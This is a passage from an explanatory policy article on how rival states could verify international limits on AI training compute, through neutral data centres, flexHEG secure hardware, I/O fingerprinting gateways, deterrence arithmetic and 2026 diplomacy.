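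The margin of error in inspections matters more as the number of chips grows. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95% of these, the remaining 360,000 hours are equivalent to 500 chips running all month, which would be too few to train a leading model. In a country with a million chips, the same 5% would be equivalent to 50,000 chips, enough for a serious violation.

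The repeated work involves the operator's most valuable secrets, including the model's weights and the training methods. Scher and Thiergart propose running it in a data centre that both sides trust, but concede that this is "a tall order". Baker and colleagues explain how such a data centre might work. The inspecting state supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it can believe the results. The inspected state controls the outer room, where it blocks radio signals, searches people on their way out and ensures that only a small, agreed amount of information leaves. Neither state has to trust the other's computers, though both have to trust the walls, the searches and their own guards.

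Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes a similar neutral data centre that both sides oversee. In this version, the inspecting state can keep its test questions secret too. A test of whether a model can help design biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator who knew the questions could train the model to pass.

Two technical problems remain. AI calculations don't always give exactly the same result when repeated, because chips round numbers and may add them up in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat could try to exploit. Inspectors may also need the same type of chip as the operator, which could be one they distrust. Imitating that chip on trusted hardware would take roughly 10,000 times as much computing, according to one expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed.

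Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but added that giving inspectors access can often replace technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in. Another fairly simple measure would be to group perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections between them and only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could then be used to answer users' questions, but not to train a large model efficiently with other groups. Inspectors would have to check the cabling but would not need to see any code.

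### A trusted processor beside every AI chip

A more ambitious proposal, called a flexHEG, would build inspection into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

A flexHEG puts an AI chip in a sealed case with a second, much simpler processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this second processor, which can track how much computing the chip does. It could then sign a statement that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. If someone tries to open the case, a separate circuit erases the signing key, so the device can no longer produce valid statements.

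The two states would not have to trust Nvidia or Huawei, because the AI chip's own reports no longer matter. Both would have to trust the second processor, its software, the case and the factories that make them, so Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be public.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that a public design may not be enough, since experts can miss a subtle weakness. They mention the suspicion that the NSA weakened Dual EC DRBG, a published standard. One remedy is for the rival states to design the device together, with each side justifying every choice. Another is to use two processors, one from each bloc, and shut the device down if their outputs differ. The device's tamper-proof enclosure is harder to agree on, because engineers can prove some properties of software and circuits mathematically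 but have no comparable method for enclosures.

The states would also have to watch production. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras and resident inspectors in the factories, random allocation of finished devices to customers, and close examination of perhaps one device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that at least one of them would be in the sample is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

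If the examiners can recognise an altered device, this is useful protection against a state that wants to train a large model in secret, which takes thousands of chips. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model might require only one altered device, and the sample would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it.

A flexHEG could also enforce rules, for example by requiring a licence to operate or by stopping the AI chip if nobody has installed an update for three months. China accused Nvidia of having that kind of power over the H20, so an agreement would have to settle who could use it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the device could require several states to approve any rule change. States could also leave enforcement out and use the device only to produce evidence.

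Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of a flexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed flexHEGs, and most of the other mechanisms a treaty would depend on, as needing more research. Aarne and Petrie hope flexHEGs will add only around 5% or 10% to the cost of a chip, but nobody has built a device that meets their standard.

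### Surrounding chips that neither side trusts

All these proposals still need at least one complicated chip or computer that somebody has to trust. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways of protecting chip production and finds that no single one is sufficient. Cankaya concludes that researchers should largely stop trying to build advanced chips that two rivals can both trust. The working paper proposes leaving the chips untrusted and controlling everything that enters or leaves the building.

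*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the central part of such a verification system in detail. All the data cables between the AI chips and the outside world run through one gateway. The gateway first overwrites small technical fields in which someone could hide a message, and sends the data on at a fixed rhythm so that the timing can't carry a message either. Some of the new values have to be random, so each state commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither state can choose the result.

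A processor that the inspecting state trusts then computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. The inspecting state receives only these fingerprints. An optical splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, gives the inspected state an exact copy of what the processor sends. The inspected state can recompute the fingerprints from its own data and check that the processor is sending nothing else.

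The inspected state keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random and ask for the data behind them. The data goes into a closed room inside the inspected state's facility. Under Cankaya's proposal, the room would have at least three sets of computers: one that the inspected state trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one from a third party. Each set confirms that the data matches the fingerprint, repeats the AI work and checks it against the rules. A result leaves the room only if all the sets agree.

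Repeating the operator's calculation takes powerful AI chips, which may also contain backdoors. Cankaya would therefore give these chips the inputs but not the result the operator reported. A small, simple device that the inspectors trust would compare the two results. A compromised chip can't copy a result it never received, so the easiest way for it to pass the check is to do the calculation correctly.

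Each state relies on its own processors, and both rely on glass fibres, cables and guards. This is better than relying on a shared chip, because an expert with a microscope can see whether an optical splitter is only glass.

The system would be good at catching false records. If 0.1% of an operator's records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. The operator would also find it hard to secretly run a large commercial service or send a finished model to another site, because it could not honestly explain the traffic.

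It has several gaps, most of which Cankaya and colleagues describe themselves:

- Work whose results never leave the building would not show up in the outgoing traffic. Catching it would require more taps or sensors inside.
- A model's answers vary slightly for innocent reasons, and these variations could carry hidden information. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.
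- The gateway does not limit hidden messages going into the data centre.
- Somebody has to make sure that the building has no other connection, such as a concealed radio.

The leak through a model's answers is the largest of these, but it may shrink if inspectors can repeat a calculation exactly, because they would no longer have to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues point out that DeepSeek published software in April 2026 that makes its model's results repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

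The system also can't show that the AI chips are free of backdoors. It makes a backdoor less useful for sending secrets out, but it wouldn't prevent a hidden function from stopping the chips or spoiling their results. An agreement might still work, since the inspectors want to know what the chips have been used for, not whether they are safe to buy.

Extra checks help only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each catch half of all violations together catch 87.5% of them, but if the same flaw defeats all three, they catch no more than one would. Cankaya therefore wants the computers in the closed room to come from separate suppliers and to share as little software as possible.

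Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has yet built or attacked one. They want a complete system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. For the four million H100s in the earlier example, which would cost $120 billion to replace, 1% would be $1.2 billion. Engineers may not be able to meet this cost target.

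### Signatures and the cryptography announcement

Many of these proposals, like attestation, rely on digital signatures, which are secure only as long as nobody can calculate the secret signing key from the public key used to check the signatures. A state that could do this could forge a chip's reports without touching the chip, so even the best tamper-proof case would not prevent it.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods used to secure internet traffic, while testing models it had not released. Engineers can't remove flaws of this kind by correcting a programming error. The companies named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both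 plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

The announcement therefore does not show that anyone can forge a chip's attestation. It does not even show whether the weaknesses are in signatures or only in other kinds of cryptography. It also does not affect the parts of the proposals that use no cryptography, such as cameras, power meters, guards and interviews.

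It is unwise to build a verification system on one older signature algorithm. A data-centre chip may be in use for years, and if its maker has fixed the algorithm in the silicon, no update can replace it. A device made for an agreement could use the post-quantum standards from the start, or sign everything with two unrelated algorithms so that a forger would have to break both.

The secrecy also creates a political problem. The companies reported their findings to the US government, so American officials may know which algorithms are weak while Chinese officials have to guess. China would have good reason to reject any signature the US might be able to forge. The companies point out that laboratories outside the US do such research too, so the US can't be sure of its own position either.

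### How much detection is enough

Sceptics doubt that good monitoring of known data centres would matter much. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the proposed measures deal with facilities inspectors already know about. They think hidden facilities are the part of the problem most likely to defeat an agreement.

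Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. It used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15%. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and a government with spies and inspectors would do better. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Developers also need less computing each year to build a model of a given ability. A violation that takes 50,000 chips today may later take 5,000, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become hopeless at some point.

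Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about new chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, only three companies make the memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential printing machines. Inspectors at these firms could follow each new chip to its data centre. They would then mainly need to search for chips that states already had when they joined the agreement. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a particular AI ability for ever. They see verification as a way to gain time for governments to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

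The other reply to the sceptics is that an agreement does not have to catch every violation. Cankaya borrows an idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who studied opponents that will cheat only if they expect to get away with it. Let q be the chance of getting caught, L the loss to a state that gets caught and G what it expects to gain by cheating. Cheating does not pay if

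q × L > G.

If a secret training run would be worth $20 billion to a state and exposure would cost it $100 billion in sanctions and lost trade, any probability of detection above 20% makes the expected cost greater than the benefit. A long violation also gives inspectors more opportunities to detect it. If they have a 5% chance of noticing it each month, independent of other months, they have a 71% chance of noticing it within two years.

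This is a good argument for modest agreements, such as a duty to test models before release, but it gets weaker as the stakes rise. A government that believes the first state to build a far more capable AI will permanently dominate the others may value success at $1 trillion. If being caught would lose it $100 billion, even certain detection would not deter it. Exposure after two years also does little good if the violation succeeded after one.

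Deterrence also depends on what happens after an alarm. A fingerprint may fail to match because a state cheated, a cable was faulty or the checking software had an error. Cankaya expects inspectors to check millions of pieces of work a day. If one in a million fails for an innocent reason, they will get several false alarms every day. If they treat each one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they ignore them all, a state can pass off cheating as a fault. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to measure the normal error rate in advance and agree on steps for investigating, but leaves those steps for others to work out.

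### The diplomacy of 2026

Governments have started to discuss limits on AI, but have published little that an inspector could check. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its own account, China said AI should be "always under human control".

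The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement included this. The promise would be very difficult to verify, because none of the systems described here could show whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or simply approved it, and no army would let a rival watch its command posts during a war.

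On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks are the closest to verification, but the proposal does not yet specify who would carry them out or what they could inspect.

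The technical work has received little funding. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024. They also found that a charitable funder expected to give a further $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for flexHEG and related hardware. Britain appears to have done more than most governments. It commissioned the flexHEG reports through ARIA, and its AI Security Institute took part in a trial with the American company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The three inspected a piece of code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to one another.

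Harack regards this trial as proof that private checks on AI already work and could begin on commercial models now. But the partners were cooperating, and the trial depended on security functions built into commercial chips. Harack warns against relying on these functions if a state such as the US or China tried hard to break them. No government is publicly known to have tested a verification device in a rival's data centre, or to have had its own intelligence service attack one and published the result.

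A group at Oxford expected to publish its first design for such hardware in late 2026 and to support working prototypes later, according to HAIGL's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) presented trusted and confidential checks as a way to reduce the danger of an AI arms race.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls as a testing ground, since the same methods for locating chips and checking their use could later help verify an international agreement. This would show how well the equipment works on thousands of real chips, but not whether rivals can accept it, because the US would be checking other countries' chips without letting anyone check its own. Two friendly states could try mutual inspection first, as Britain and Norway did. Each would install the other's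 device in one of its data centres and invite outside experts to try to make it leak data or report false results.
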